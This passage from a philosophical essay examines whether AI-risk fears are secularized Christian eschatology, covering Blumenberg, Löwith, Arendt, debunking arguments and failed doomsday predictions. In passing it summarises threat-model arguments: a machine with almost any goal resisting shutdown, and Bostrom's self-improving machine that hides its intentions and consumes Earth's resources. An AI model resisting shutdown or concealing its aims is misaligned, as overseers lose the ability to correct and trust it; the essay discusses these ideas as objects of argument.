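Blumenberg first answered Löwith at a philosophy congress in 1962, with Löwith in attendance. He began by arguing that the burden of proof falls on anyone who calls an idea secularized. "Secularization" had been a legal term for the taking of Church property, most famously in 1803, when German princes took over Church lands. Anyone who says that a prince took a monastery has to identify the monastery and show that the Church owned it and that the prince took it. Blumenberg asked for the same evidence about ideas. The claimant has to show that the content is the same before and after, that it belonged to Christianity first, and that someone took it from Christianity.

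He then argued that progress fails on each point.

Eschatology and the idea of progress differ in content. Eschatology, in a passage that Griffioen quotes, "speaks of an event breaking into history" from outside, while progress extrapolates from something already going on inside history. A farmer who expects ten more years of growing harvests because the last ten years' harvests grew has a different kind of belief from one who expects an angel to put an end to farming, even though both beliefs are about the future. The mood is different too, because for most of Christian history people feared the end more than they hoped for it.

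Original ownership is also doubtful. The earliest Christians expected Christ to return almost at once. When he didn't, the urgent expectation faded and the Church had to settle down in the world. Around the year 200, Tertullian wrote that Christians prayed for the end to be postponed. So medieval Christianity no longer had the pure hope that modern thinkers are supposed to have taken from it. Nor was there a theft, because the Church had done much of the secularizing itself by making room for an ordinary human future.

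Blumenberg also proposed another origin for the idea of progress. In the seventeenth century, scientists found that people who shared a method could build on one another's results over generations and go beyond Aristotle. Meanwhile, writers argued over whether modern literature could equal that of the ancients, and some decided that it could. Both experiences suggested that people could improve things, but not that improvement was inevitable.

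Blumenberg still had to explain why Hegel and Comte claimed that history as a whole was bound to improve. He attributed this to a process he called reoccupation. Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole was for, and when people stopped believing its answer, they still felt obliged to give one. They used the idea of progress, which Blumenberg thought had not been inherited from Christianity. To make it answer the question, philosophers stretched a modest idea, that things can get better, into a law of history that the evidence couldn't support.

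Blumenberg accepted that Christianity had shaped the grand theories of progress but denied that it had supplied their content. He wasn't defending those theories either. As VoegelinView's *Modernity and Secularization (Pt. 1)* points out, his defence of the modern age doesn't extend to "the religion of progress".

Blumenberg also reversed Voegelin's charge. The Gnostics thought the world was beyond repair and wanted to leave it, whereas modern people tried to repair it. Blumenberg traced this change to the late Middle Ages, when theologians such as Ockham stressed God's unlimited power so heavily that people could no longer count on the world having been made for their benefit. They responded by trying to make the world serve them. He therefore called the modern age the second overcoming of Gnosticism.

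### Was Blumenberg fair to Löwith?

Löwith reviewed the book in 1968 and complained that Blumenberg had set conditions that, on Blumenberg's own account, nobody could meet. He had a point. Ideas change as they pass from one person to another, and when a philosopher takes an idea from a theologian, the theologian still has it, so the comparison with land is imperfect. But historians can still show that one idea came from another. Darwin said that reading Malthus on population gave him the key to natural selection, and his notebooks support his account. A critic who had a distinctive shared idea and similar documentary evidence would meet any reasonable version of Blumenberg's demand.

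Löwith also thought it could hardly be an accident that Christian Europe produced a philosophy of history and the Greeks never did. Blumenberg could agree, since he thought Christianity had supplied the question. By this stage, the two men agreed that Christianity had mattered but disagreed about how.

Griffioen argues that Blumenberg attacked a claim Löwith never made, that progress was illegitimate because it came from Christianity. On this reading, Löwith judged the idea of progress by the standards of pure faith and pure reason and found that it met neither. A believer doesn't expect salvation from history, and someone who looks at history without faith sees no sign that it is heading anywhere. If that is right, anyone who wants to use Löwith against AI forecasts has to show that the forecasts fail by the standards of reason, not just that they have Christian origins.

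The German philosophers Hans-Georg Gadamer and Jürgen Habermas found a weakness in Blumenberg's alternative. Blumenberg doubted that anyone could identify the same content across several centuries, but he didn't make clear why it should be any easier to identify the same question. His English translator, Robert Wallace, makes the difficulty a little worse by explaining that the inherited "question" is often more like a need that people feel without putting it into words. It is harder for a historian to identify a need that Comte never expressed than to look up what he wrote.

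Schmitt also replied, in the afterword to his last book. *Legitimacy of the Modern Age?*, a handbook chapter on the quarrel, describes his criticism as fundamental. Schmitt thought legitimacy came from a line of descent, as it does in a royal family, so he found it odd to call an age legitimate because it had broken with its past.

Scholars still disagree about who won the debate, and even about how far apart Löwith and Blumenberg were. The philosopher Odo Marquard thought that they held fundamentally the same position and that the controversy disguised this. *Hans Blumenberg, l'eschatologie désamorcée* (2013) finds Blumenberg's criticism of Löwith "not very convincing" and stresses how close their views were, since both wanted to keep eschatology out of politics. Torbidoni (2020) contends that they were arguing at different levels, which Blumenberg failed to notice. Gordon (2019), in *Secularization,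 Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, looks for a way to build on Blumenberg's work without repeating his errors. Critics who treat "secularized eschatology" as an established finding rely on one side of an argument that has lasted more than sixty years.

### Is a shoe heel a hammer?

The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that a modern idea does not become a religion just because it does the job a religious idea used to do. In 1953 she took part in a published exchange on religion and politics with the French sociologist Jules Monnerot, who regarded communism as a secular religion. She objected to defining things by their function alone, because then anything that does the same job counts as the same thing. By that reasoning, she said, the heel of her shoe would be a hammer because she used it to drive nails into the wall.

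Arendt's main complaint was that the method ignores what people believe. A communist who says there is no God is making a claim about God, and calling him religious ignores that claim. She also thought that communism trained its followers to stop asking religious questions instead of giving them answers. If so, communism did not take over religion's role in answering those questions, as Blumenberg thought it had.

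The best defence of functional definitions starts from Arendt's own example, because "hammer" is itself a word for a function. Archaeologists call a pebble a hammerstone if someone used it to strike other stones, whatever it looks like, and dents in Arendt's heel would likewise be evidence of how she used it. Definitions of religion that require a god, meanwhile, leave out some forms of Buddhism. A functional definition can also be fairer, since it can keep the government from excusing one pacifist and jailing another who is just as serious. In 1965, the US Supreme Court ruled that a man with no orthodox belief in God could refuse military service on religious grounds if a sincere belief held the place in his life that God holds in a believer's.

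The term is useful, and it may well fit a group that gives its members a purpose, a moral code and most of their friends. A sociologist who classifies the group this way might predict that leaving it will hurt. But the classification doesn't show where the group's ideas came from, just as using the heel of a shoe as a hammer, in Arendt's example, doesn't show that the heel was copied from one.

### Two ideas about AI

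The intelligence explosion seems at first to support Löwith, because it gives history a direction and a climax. It poses a bigger problem for Blumenberg than ordinary progress does, because it is supposed to be a sudden break, after which we can predict little from past trends. Blumenberg also argued that medieval fear of the end could hardly have turned into modern optimism, but that argument doesn't apply to people who dread superintelligence.

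The rest of Blumenberg's test counts against the critic. An intelligence explosion would start inside history, with a machine that people build, rather than with an intervention from outside. Medieval Christians feared damnation, which, unlike an intelligence explosion, requires a judge. There is also documentary evidence that the idea has a source outside Christianity, since Turing and Good took the image of a runaway process from nuclear physics.

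Blumenberg's concept of reoccupation explains more. He separated the modest claim that things can improve from the grand claim that they must, and the same distinction applies to the intelligence explosion. The modest claim is that machines able to design machines might improve faster than we expect. Good went further when he said that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and Kurzweil went much further when he predicted that the universe would wake up, but the modest claim doesn't support either conclusion.

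Moynihan, who applies Blumenberg to AI, proposes that people overstretch sound ideas to meet needs that religion left behind. Like Blumenberg, he blames Christianity more than the ideas that followed it, because Christianity promised that history would turn out to have a meaning, didn't deliver, and left them to supply one. He adds that habits of thought fade slowly, citing Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist who wrote with great feeling about how the eventual death of the universe would undo everything people had achieved. Moynihan thinks people can feel cheated of something only if part of them still believes it was theirs. That may be true of Russell, but people can also grieve a loss without having been promised anything, as when a library burns down.

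The proposal fits the second idea better, the hope that an aligned AI will settle all human problems. Moynihan compares this hope to the Christian millennium, and on Löwith's account it is the millennium, with a machine as ruler. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held an early version of the hope. In the seventeenth century, he planned a symbolic language in which people could resolve disputes by calculation. Two philosophers who disagreed would sit down and say, "Let us calculate." Leibniz was a Lutheran who wanted to reunite the churches and thought that missionaries could use his language to establish the true religion. His plan is the kind of documented link between Christian hopes and computing that critics seldom supply. But it also shows that it is hard to say which part of such a hope is Christian, because people can check a calculation whatever they believe about God.

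On Blumenberg's account, it is sound to think that a very capable machine could help cure diseases and answer many scientific questions, but expecting it to end disagreement about how to live overstretches that idea. Moynihan draws on Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas who held that some great goods can't exist together, so every choice between them involves a loss. A machine might tell a woman exactly what her life would be like if she emigrated and if she stayed near her parents, but she would still have to give up one of those lives. If Berlin was right, more intelligence can't remove that kind of problem, so no machine could fulfill the hope of ending disagreement about how to live.

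Whether a religious need led people to overstretch the idea is a separate question. Moynihan attributes the hope to "some" without naming anyone, and Yudkowsky and Soares, the obvious candidates, reject it. Companies raising money also have a reason to say their product will solve everything. Moynihan's explanation would need evidence that people who had absorbed the religious promise stretch the idea further than those who hadn't. We can also find the overstretching without any religious history, using a little arithmetic in Good's case and the woman's choice in the other. The religious history could at most explain why clever people failed to notice it.

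### Christians who still agree with Löwith

Two essays by Christians take Löwith's side, and both rely on the same joke by Kurzweil, who answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists. Blumenberg had already dealt with this kind of evidence when he discussed the Communist Manifesto, whose language can sound like preaching. He thought such language showed "a constant function for consciousness", while the content could be quite different. By that reasoning, Kurzweil's answer shows that AI fills the place of God for him, but not that his idea of AI came from Christianity. The God in his answer is also something engineers would have to build, which is very different from a God who made the world.

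An essay in Comment, a Christian magazine, draws on the German Catholic philosopher Josef Pieper, who published *The End of Time* in 1950, when nuclear weapons were new. Pieper argued that Western philosophies of history are made from parts of the Christian story of the end, and that those parts change meaning outside it. The essay compares this to a "theological lab leak". In the Christian story, God will put things right after a catastrophe. In the secular versions, everything depends on us, so people swing between visions of utopia and ruin. The essay describes the singularity as a secularized *parousia*, or second coming, in which a godlike AI creates heaven on earth. It calls such origins "trivially easy" to demonstrate, and Blumenberg distrusted the method for that ease.

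Comment makes a more interesting claim about psychology, that secular stories of the end paralyse people, while Christians who are certain of the ending are free to act. Its example is hurricanes, which people prepare for when they are sure a storm will hit and tend to put off preparing for when they are unsure. That is true of hurricanes, but people who board up their windows are trusting the weather forecast and the plywood, and they needn't believe that all will be well. The essay's diagnosis is also hard to test, because it counts both frantic efforts to save the world and carefree inaction as forms of despair, so almost nothing a worried person does could count against it.

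The essay then advises Christians to resist "AI safetyism", because extraordinary measures to make the future safe lead towards authoritarian rule. This is much the same worry as Thiel's, and it doesn't depend on theology. The essay's theological argument is less secure. It says Christians don't fear the apocalypse but pray for it with the words "Thy kingdom come", yet Tertullian's Christians knew that prayer and also prayed for the apocalypse to be delayed.

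First Things' *The Singularity Has Already Happened* relies on the French thinker René Girard, who believed that early societies kept the peace by turning on a scapegoat, and that the crucifixion discredited the practice by revealing that the victim was innocent. In Girard's view, people invented science because they had stopped burning witches. They could no longer blame a witch for a bad harvest, so they had to look for natural causes. The dates count against this. Europe's witch trials peaked in the decades around 1600, more than fifteen centuries after the crucifixion, and Johannes Kepler published his third law of planetary motion in 1619 while his mother was facing accusations of witchcraft.

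The same First Things essay finds secularized Christian eschatology in AI panic, transhumanism, environmentalists' calls for economies to shrink, and the belief that cryptocurrency will redeem our monetary sins. Blumenberg collected claims like these. But the essay doesn't treat the diagnosis as a reason to relax about AI. It says that for a Christian the only true singularity was the incarnation, but that people may still need to prepare for a future with superintelligence.

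## When does the origin of a belief give a reason to doubt it?

Other critics do treat the diagnosis as a reason to relax about AI. To reach that conclusion from a claim about Christianity, they need a further claim about how a belief's origin affects the reasons for holding it. Philosophers have long argued about this, mostly in connection with God and morality.

### The genetic fallacy and its exceptions

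Some 2,500 years ago, the Greek poet Xenophanes remarked that people imagine gods with human bodies and clothes, and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods like horses. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, uses the remark to show the appeal and limits of arguing from a belief's origin. The remark makes us doubt Greek religion at once, but it doesn't show that the Greeks were wrong, since the gods might happen to look like people. Concluding that a belief is false merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, a term the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel introduced in 1934.

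In a 1938 book, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery", how someone came upon a theory, from the "context of justification", whether the theory is any good. Philosophers have widely accepted the distinction since then, according to *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward 2010). Reichenbach seems to have had a pressing reason to draw it, because the Nazis, as Srinivasan recounts, were condemning theories of "Jewish origin", including his. He lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and wrote the book in Istanbul.

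People judge beliefs by their origins all the time, and often they are right to. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Hardly anyone can check its moves by working through all the positions, so we trust a move because we know how the program finds it. His contrasting example is August Kekulé, the chemist who said he first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Dreams are a poor way to learn about molecules, but experiments have since confirmed the ring, so the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky thinks we do need to ask where an idea came from when the evidence isn't clear-cut, but if technical arguments exist, he gives them priority over guesses about people's motives.

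This advice applies to Yudkowsky's own argument that AI will kill everyone. No experiment supports that argument in the way that experiments support the benzene ring, so by his own standard its origin matters somewhat. He also tells readers to be extremely suspicious if they still believe "the early suggestions of a source you later rejected". Yudkowsky rejected the Judaism of his childhood, which promised a transformed world, and then spent his youth expecting the singularity to bring one. He could fairly answer that he got the idea of the singularity from Vernor Vinge, and that he later gave up much of what he had first believed about it. Still, his advice gives him a reason to check his expectations again, though not to abandon them.

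### How a debunking argument works

A debunking argument is a more careful relative of the genetic fallacy. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds examples in debates about morality, mathematics, colour, free will and time. They all move from a claim about what does or doesn't explain a belief to a low opinion of its credentials. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the standard form. With a proviso about independent grounds, which he also discusses, it runs like this:

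1. A person believes *p* because of some process X.
2. X does not track whether *p* is true.
3. So the person's belief in *p* is unjustified, unless they have independent grounds for it.

Roughly, a process tracks the truth if it tends to lead people to believe *p* when *p* is true and not to believe it when *p* is false. Looking out of the window tracks whether it is raining, but flipping a coin doesn't. Someone who learns that their belief about the rain came from a coin flip should give it up, even though the belief may be true.

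The causal premise requires more than critics usually provide. Every belief has causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and that doesn't count against relativity. A debunker has to show that the proposed cause explains the belief so fully that no truth-tracking process helps explain it.

Kahane illustrates the difficulty with Karl Marx, who apparently suffered from an agonising skin disease. Someone has suggested that the disease led to his views on alienation, his idea that workers become strangers to their own work. If so, the disease may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had other reasons to believe. Or it may have given him the belief and led him to look for reasons, and he may have found good ones. A religious childhood could affect someone's views about AI in either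 way.

Kahane calls debunking arguments "purely negative" because they can take away someone's justification for believing *p* but can't show that *p* is false. The belief that *p* is false may have an equally bad origin.

Debunking does the most damage to beliefs that rest on intuition alone, because they have no other support. Such beliefs are common in ethics. Kahane quotes the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who suggests that we may think as we do about abortion, suicide and euthanasia because Christianity dominated our society for two thousand years. Singer was making a religious-origins critique of other people's views, and his own writing on charity helped to inspire effective altruism, one of the movements that critics call religious. Kahane regards such historical explanations as "at best sketchy speculations".

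Ideas about AI risk include both kinds of belief. The claim that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off rests on reasoning that anyone can check for mistakes. The feeling that a universe without minds would be a terrible waste is closer to an intuition, and Moynihan connects it with an old religious preference for a full universe. Debunking that feeling would weaken some of the longtermists' case for caring about the far future, but it wouldn't affect the claim about switching machines off or the wish of people alive today to go on living.

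### Oxford, Harvard and a puppy

The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He came to accept a sharp distinction between sentences true by definition, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and sentences true because of how the world is. He later realised that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept the distinction, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

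In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when someone in Cohen's position should worry. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought nobody should. He held that if your reasons are good, you can count yourself lucky that your upbringing led you to them. Vavova thinks this would let people ignore even overwhelming signs that their thinking had gone wrong, such as learning that a hypnotist had made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine.

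Her main example is an imaginary experiment in which you watch a short video, read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that a puppy would do your grandmother good. The experimenters then tell you that hidden images in the video primed half the participants to read the data in a particular way, but they won't say whether you were one of them. You can't reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you therefore weren't primed, because that argument assumes the belief you now have reason to doubt.

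Vavova concludes that you should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if neither it nor your assessment of it relies on the belief or the arguments for it. The mere possibility of error isn't enough, because everyone always faces it. The letter gives you reason for doubt because it makes error fairly probable.

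White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is more sceptical about this worry. He points out that some causes of a belief are also grounds for it. For example, he thinks that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Where the causes aren't grounds, he suspects that cases like Cohen's bother us simply because intelligent people disagree with us. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone in a country, nobody would be left to disagree, but their beliefs would still be open to doubt.

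Under Vavova's principle, a critic of AI risk must identify an influence and give independent reason to think it misleads people on this subject. Christianity is not currently a promising candidate, because the crude comparison between AI researchers educated in Asia and in North America did not support the critic's case.

LessWrong is a better candidate, because it could shape rationalists' beliefs as Oxford shaped Cohen's. Suppose people who join the community tend to end up expecting extinction, while equally able people who study the same arguments elsewhere tend not to. A worried rationalist would then have Cohen's problem, and rereading the arguments they already find convincing wouldn't solve it. A sceptic whose colleagues all laugh at the subject would have the same problem. This would be a serious genealogical criticism, but it would have nothing to do with religion.

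Srinivasan doubts that any principle of this kind can do what the critic wants. She imagines a critic who says that she is a feminist only because of left-wing indoctrination, and that with a different education she would think otherwise. She would answer that she doesn't simply believe what people taught her, but has reflected on women's experiences, including her own. She and the critic describe how she formed her beliefs differently, and she thinks nobody can choose between the descriptions without first deciding whether feminism is right.

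The dispute about Yudkowsky is similar. His critics say that he believes an old story in new words, while he says that he follows an argument about what capable machines with the wrong goals would do. To decide which description is better, we have to judge whether his argument is good enough to persuade someone who had never heard the story, even though debunking was supposed to make that unnecessary.

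### What the existence of believers shows

People's belief in something is sometimes evidence for it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, discusses arguments that look for the best explanation of why people hold a belief and conclude from it that the belief is probably true. If forty people run out of a cinema shouting "fire", the best explanation is usually a fire. Klement adds that another account of the belief's origin can defeat such an argument. If you learn that a prankster set off the alarm, you lose your reason to think the cinema is burning, but you gain no evidence that it isn't.

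Some invented numbers show how much a critic can achieve this way. Say that you put the probability that AI poses a serious risk at 0.2 before you consider what anyone else thinks. Say also that a well-informed person comes to believe in the risk with probability 0.6 if it is serious and 0.2 if it isn't. Then you meet a believer. By Bayes's theorem,

> *P*(serious | belief) = (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.43

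Now a critic convinces you that culture alone produces the belief, so that people hold it equally often whether or not the risk is serious. If that rate is 0.4 in both cases, the sum becomes 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.32), which is 0.2, and any other rate gives the same answer as long as it is equal in both cases. The critic has taken you back to where you started. To push you below 0.2, the critic would have to show that people are more likely to believe in the risk when it isn't serious, and a fondness for apocalyptic stories doesn't imply that. (A record of failed prophecies is a different argument, about how often such predictions come true.)

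Culture might also explain only part of the belief. Suppose half of all people believe in the risk because of culture, whether or not it is serious, while the other half respond as before. People then believe in the risk with probability 0.8 if it is serious and 0.6 if it isn't, and meeting a believer raises your probability that the risk is serious from 0.2 to 0.25. *Etiological information and diminishing justification* (Silva 2018) also treats the effect of learning a belief's origin as a matter of degree. A theist who learns that her faith is due to her upbringing can reasonably become slightly less confident, and Silva argues that the discovery can also affect how well justified her belief is.

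The effect on you also depends on what else you know. If you have studied the arguments about AI and found them fairly good, they may already have raised your probability to 0.43 or beyond, and learning about the believers' childhoods won't lower it. In that case, the believers' agreement adds little evidence, because the same arguments may have persuaded them. But most voters and government ministers have no time to study the arguments and rely on which experts are worried, so a good genealogical critique should move them much more than it moves a specialist.

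### Thelot's inference

Critics seldom explain how they get from saying that AI warnings resemble earlier apocalyptic ones to dismissing them. Thelot (2026) comes close in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay published by the SSRC. Thelot states that the AI apocalypse is no different from earlier ones, then writes that, given the similarities, policymakers need to worry less about the warnings, which are more interesting for the "repressed ancient anxieties" they express.

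This inference needs five premises. Thelot states the first two and leaves the other three unstated:

1. The warnings have the same structure as religious stories about the end.
2. People give the warnings because of ancient anxieties.
3. Those anxieties don't track real dangers.
4. The warnings have no other good grounds.
5. Policymakers can give less attention to a warning that has no good grounds.

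The structure matches less well than the essay suggests. Thelot's template of an apocalyptic story has six steps: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. The prophecy in the template warns people to prepare, but in the AI version it promises that technology will free us from our mortal bodies. Usually only the worthy survive the trials, whereas in the AI version people lose their jobs regardless of merit. The AI version also takes the promise and the utopia from optimists and the threat from pessimists, so neither group believes the whole story. Thelot also says that in both narratives the cataclysm is inevitable and necessary for paradise. Yet in the fifth step an AI researcher prevents it, and people who fear extinction think it would make paradise impossible.

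Thelot offers no evidence about causes beyond the similarities themselves. Thelot cites no letters or interviews, and doesn't compare people who have these anxieties with people who don't. The word "repressed" makes the claim nearly impossible to test, because someone who denies having the anxiety may be repressing it.

The idea that ancient anxieties are unreliable is partly right. If people dread comets as readily as plagues, their dread is a poor guide to which of them is deadly. But it isn't worthless, because plagues, floods and invasions do happen. 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch are Jewish visions of the end written after a Roman army destroyed Jerusalem. Their predictions of when God would rescue the Jews were wrong, but they were responding to a real disaster.

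The essay is weakest in dealing with reasons for the warnings that don't depend on religion. A debunking argument has to address such reasons. Thelot summarises Bostrom's argument at some length, including a machine that improves itself, follows its goal blindly, hides its intentions and uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. Thelot calls such a machine "quasi-magical" but never says which step of the argument fails.

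Governments also act on dangers that probably won't materialise. After the 1953 flood, Dutch planners decided to protect the most populous part of their coast against a storm expected about once in 10,000 years. A reader who accepted all of Thelot's other premises and went back to a probability of 0.2, or one far lower, would still have to compare AI with other problems. They might decide that the other problems deserve priority, but the resemblance between AI risk and the book of Revelation wouldn't be the reason.

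The inference would also dismiss warnings that Thelot takes seriously. The essay's time of trials includes mass unemployment, algorithmic manipulation and growing social instability. If fitting the template makes a warning matter less for policy, these warnings matter less too. Thelot also complains that facial recognition software misidentifies Black and brown people and that hiring software excludes disabled applicants. Those complaints rest on their own evidence, so a resemblance to scripture wouldn't weaken them. An argument that AI could cause human extinction should likewise be judged on its evidence.

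### A priest's cosmology and an abolitionist hymn

We can test the argument that a belief is doubtful because it resembles religious doctrine by applying it to the Big Bang theory, which is now well supported. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom", an idea that plainly resembled Genesis. In 1951 Pope Pius XII welcomed this sort of cosmology as support for the doctrine of creation, to Lemaître's dismay. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who coined the name "Big Bang" but never accepted the theory, thought its supporters were attached to the Genesis account of creation. Then in 1965 physicists reported faint radiation coming from every part of the sky, as expected if the early universe had been hot.

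Someone who had rejected the Big Bang theory because it resembled Genesis would have been wrong. Lemaître had always had other grounds for it in Einstein's equations and in measurements of how fast galaxies were moving away. But the comparison gives only limited support to people who fear AI, because the Big Bang theory passed a severe test and the argument about extinction from AI hasn't passed a similar one. Lemaître's case shows that Thelot's kind of inference is unreliable, but its conclusion about AI could still be right.

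The campaign against slavery was even more religious. Quakers and evangelicals did much of the campaigning, and many of them expected God to judge the nation. Julia Ward Howe's "Battle Hymn of the Republic", which Union soldiers sang in the American Civil War, takes its image of God's wrath as a winepress from Revelation. A legislator who reasoned from such similarities would have given slavery a lower priority. Defenders of slavery quoted the Bible too, so the legislator couldn't have judged which side was right by whether its beliefs had a Christian origin.

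Human rights are a harder case because no instrument can detect them. In the American Declaration of Independence, people's rights come from their Creator. Srinivasan notes that a critic could say we think in terms of equality and human rights only because someone trained us to. A defender can answer that people of several faiths and none drafted the Universal Declaration of 1948, which doesn't mention God, or that rights protect people from abuses we know about. If neither answer satisfies you, the belief's origin might reasonably make you less sure about rights. But if you dismiss worries about AI on the grounds that they came from Christianity, consistency requires you to dismiss the right not to be tortured on the same grounds.

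### Turning the method on the critics

The EA Forum post that applied the religious-origins critique to Gebru and Torres themselves gives their outlook a longer acronym than TESCREAL. It traces their distrust of progress from Catholic and royalist Anglican attacks on Calvinism, through the reactionary Romantics of the nineteenth century and various literary movements, to the environmental and anti-globalisation activism of the 1990s.

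Readers of the post raised sensible objections. One asked whether it was satire. Another doubted that secular people who think the singularity is silly are secretly taking sides in a centuries-old Christian debate, and pointed out that Gebru and Torres don't oppose all technology, only what they see as a particular group's fantasies about it. A third was fascinated but asked how to check whether the history was true, and the writer admitted that they should have cited sources more diligently.

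Almost all of this applies equally to the claim that AI researchers are secretly repeating the book of Revelation. One reader did defend the post, suggesting that critics of technology had absorbed disputable ideas from a tradition that began in theology, ideas that now seemed to them like common sense. That may be true of Gebru and Torres, and of Yudkowsky too.

Even the joke about engineers who worship a machine they built has a biblical ancestor, though that doesn't make the joke any worse. In the book of Isaiah, a man burns half a log to bake bread, carves the other half into a god, and prays to it.

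Srinivasan argues that if a belief is unjustified whenever it depends on the accidents of someone's culture, then belief in that principle is unjustified too, because it depends on where a person studied. She observes that one popular version of the principle is especially common among philosophers who trained at Oxford in recent years. A critic who relies on this principle might still be right, but can't give anyone a good reason to agree.

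People on both sides may also have motives for their beliefs. An investor with a large stake in an AI company would like the risk to be small, while a researcher whose salary depends on fear of AI may find it easy to believe that the risk is large. Each might therefore discount the other's confidence, but they would still have to discuss whether anyone can control a machine more capable than its makers.

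### What a genealogy is good for

Learning that a belief has a suspect origin can worry you without justifying giving up the belief. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases". The discovery still gives you a practical reason to look into the matter further. Someone who worries about AI and notices how closely their forecast follows an old story is in roughly this position.

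Apocalyptic stories divide the future into salvation and damnation, and Kelly complained that talk about AI leaves out everything in between. A person who noticed this could estimate the odds of less dramatic futures. Progress might stall for thirty years. AI might become very capable but remain expensive and unreliable. Humans might keep control of AI, but with that control concentrated in the few companies or governments that own it. If the person's forecast had left these futures out, then tracing the belief to its religious origins has exposed a real mistake, though correcting it takes evidence about AI.

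Thelot's essay is strongest when it uses the comparison this way. Stories about the end of the world are about who enters the kingdom, so Thelot asks who could afford the technologies that promise escape from the body. A forecast about what AI will do for "humanity" can easily leave that question out.

A genealogy can also explain why an idea spreads. Geraci's account of why Moravec and Kurzweil are popular may be correct even if he is wrong about where they got their ideas. People repeat both true and false stories for bad reasons, so explaining why an idea spreads does little to show whether it is true. Such an explanation can still be useful, for example in understanding why a newspaper gives more space to extinction than to hiring software.

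Srinivasan adds that a genealogy can reveal what effects our ideas have, which is a separate matter from whether they are justified. Suppose that talk of a godlike machine helps companies raise money or makes ordinary regulation seem pointless. Those effects would matter whether or not anyone ever builds such a machine, and they might be a reason to talk about it differently, but they wouldn't be a reason to think it impossible.

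Anyone who meets a genealogical critique, of AI risk or of anything else, can ask:

- Which features do the two ideas share, and do stories that nobody calls religious share them too?
- What evidence, apart from the resemblance, connects one idea with the other?
- Does the proposed cause explain the whole belief, or only why someone became interested in the subject?
- Would that cause produce the belief just as often if the belief were true as if it were false?
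- What other grounds do believers give, and what is wrong with them?
- How probable was the claim before anyone counted the believers as evidence?
- Would the same reasoning discredit something that the critic accepts, including the critique itself?

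## Do failed predictions of the end of the world count against AI-risk forecasts?

Wherever ideas about AI came from, a critic can point to the track record of doomsday predictions. People have been predicting the end of the world for thousands of years, and the world is still here. Conway Hall, a London venue for humanist debate, has collected some of the predicted dates. The Jehovah's Witnesses have given 1874, 1914, 1925, 1941 and 1975. Edward Irving's Catholic Apostolic Church expected Christ to return between 1838 and 1855, and it died out because it had no way of appointing new clergy after that.

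The argument from failed predictions does not depend on whether the book of Revelation influenced Yudkowsky. It could also do more than a debunking argument, which can only take away a reason for believing something. If forecasts of a certain kind nearly always fail, that is a reason to think the next one will fail too.

### A man says that God is coming

An effective altruist who doubts the case for AI risk imagines a man who says that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 200 years and perhaps in 20. The man says that everyone will die, or worse, if people haven't prepared, but that if they have, they will enjoy heaven on earth and their descendants may spread across the galaxy. The skeptic thinks that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment have this form, and gives such claims almost no weight because humanity has heard many of them and all have been wrong so far.

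Other effective altruists replied with examples of warnings that came true. In 1942, a physicist could have warned that atomic weapons were coming, in ten years or a hundred, and might end humanity. In January 2020, a doctor could have warned that a new disease might kill millions unless officials locked down a province at once. In 1519, a scout could have told the Aztec emperor that strangers, who would take his capital two years later, had landed on the coast in giant boats. The emperor's priests had often warned that the sun might not rise, and it always had, so he might have ignored the scout too.

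The conquest is the best of these examples, because a few hundred Spaniards were vastly outnumbered and won partly through better technology, though smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped them. The atomic example is only half a success, since the weapons arrived but extinction didn't. And whoever chose these examples already knew how they had turned out. A fair count would also include false alarms, such as the one in 1976, when American health officials feared a deadly swine flu and vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

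The storyteller responded by narrowing the claim to predictions that a godlike creature is coming, and that we will have heaven on earth if we do the right things first and perish if we don't. Another effective altruist answered that the conquest of the Americas still fits the "perish" half rather well, but that real cases of the heavenly half are much harder to find. If so, history gives less support to hopes that AI will bring paradise than to fears of AI.

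Someone else changed the story so that the man shows you that anyone who learns the right words can pray to this God and get results. Companies already make billions from industrial prayer, and the prayers work better every year. You would be foolish to keep treating him like the other prophets. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that nothing is coming, because AI systems exist and people can watch them improve. It is a weaker answer to someone who doubts that AI systems will kill us, since a God who grants prayers today may or may not be dangerous when it arrives.

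The storyteller later took the more modest view that people from cultures shaped by Christianity and related religions may use messianic language to express their hopes and fears about AI. That would be a reason to distrust the messianic version of the story, but not to be complacent about AI.

### Choosing the past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases that a person uses to judge a new one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that an event "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem*, 2014). An insurer faces this problem when estimating the risk of death for a 40-year-old vegetarian who climbs mountains, because vegetarians, climbers and 40-year-olds die at different rates.

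Some invented numbers show how much the choice matters. Laplace had a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen next time if it has happened *s* times in *n* past cases:

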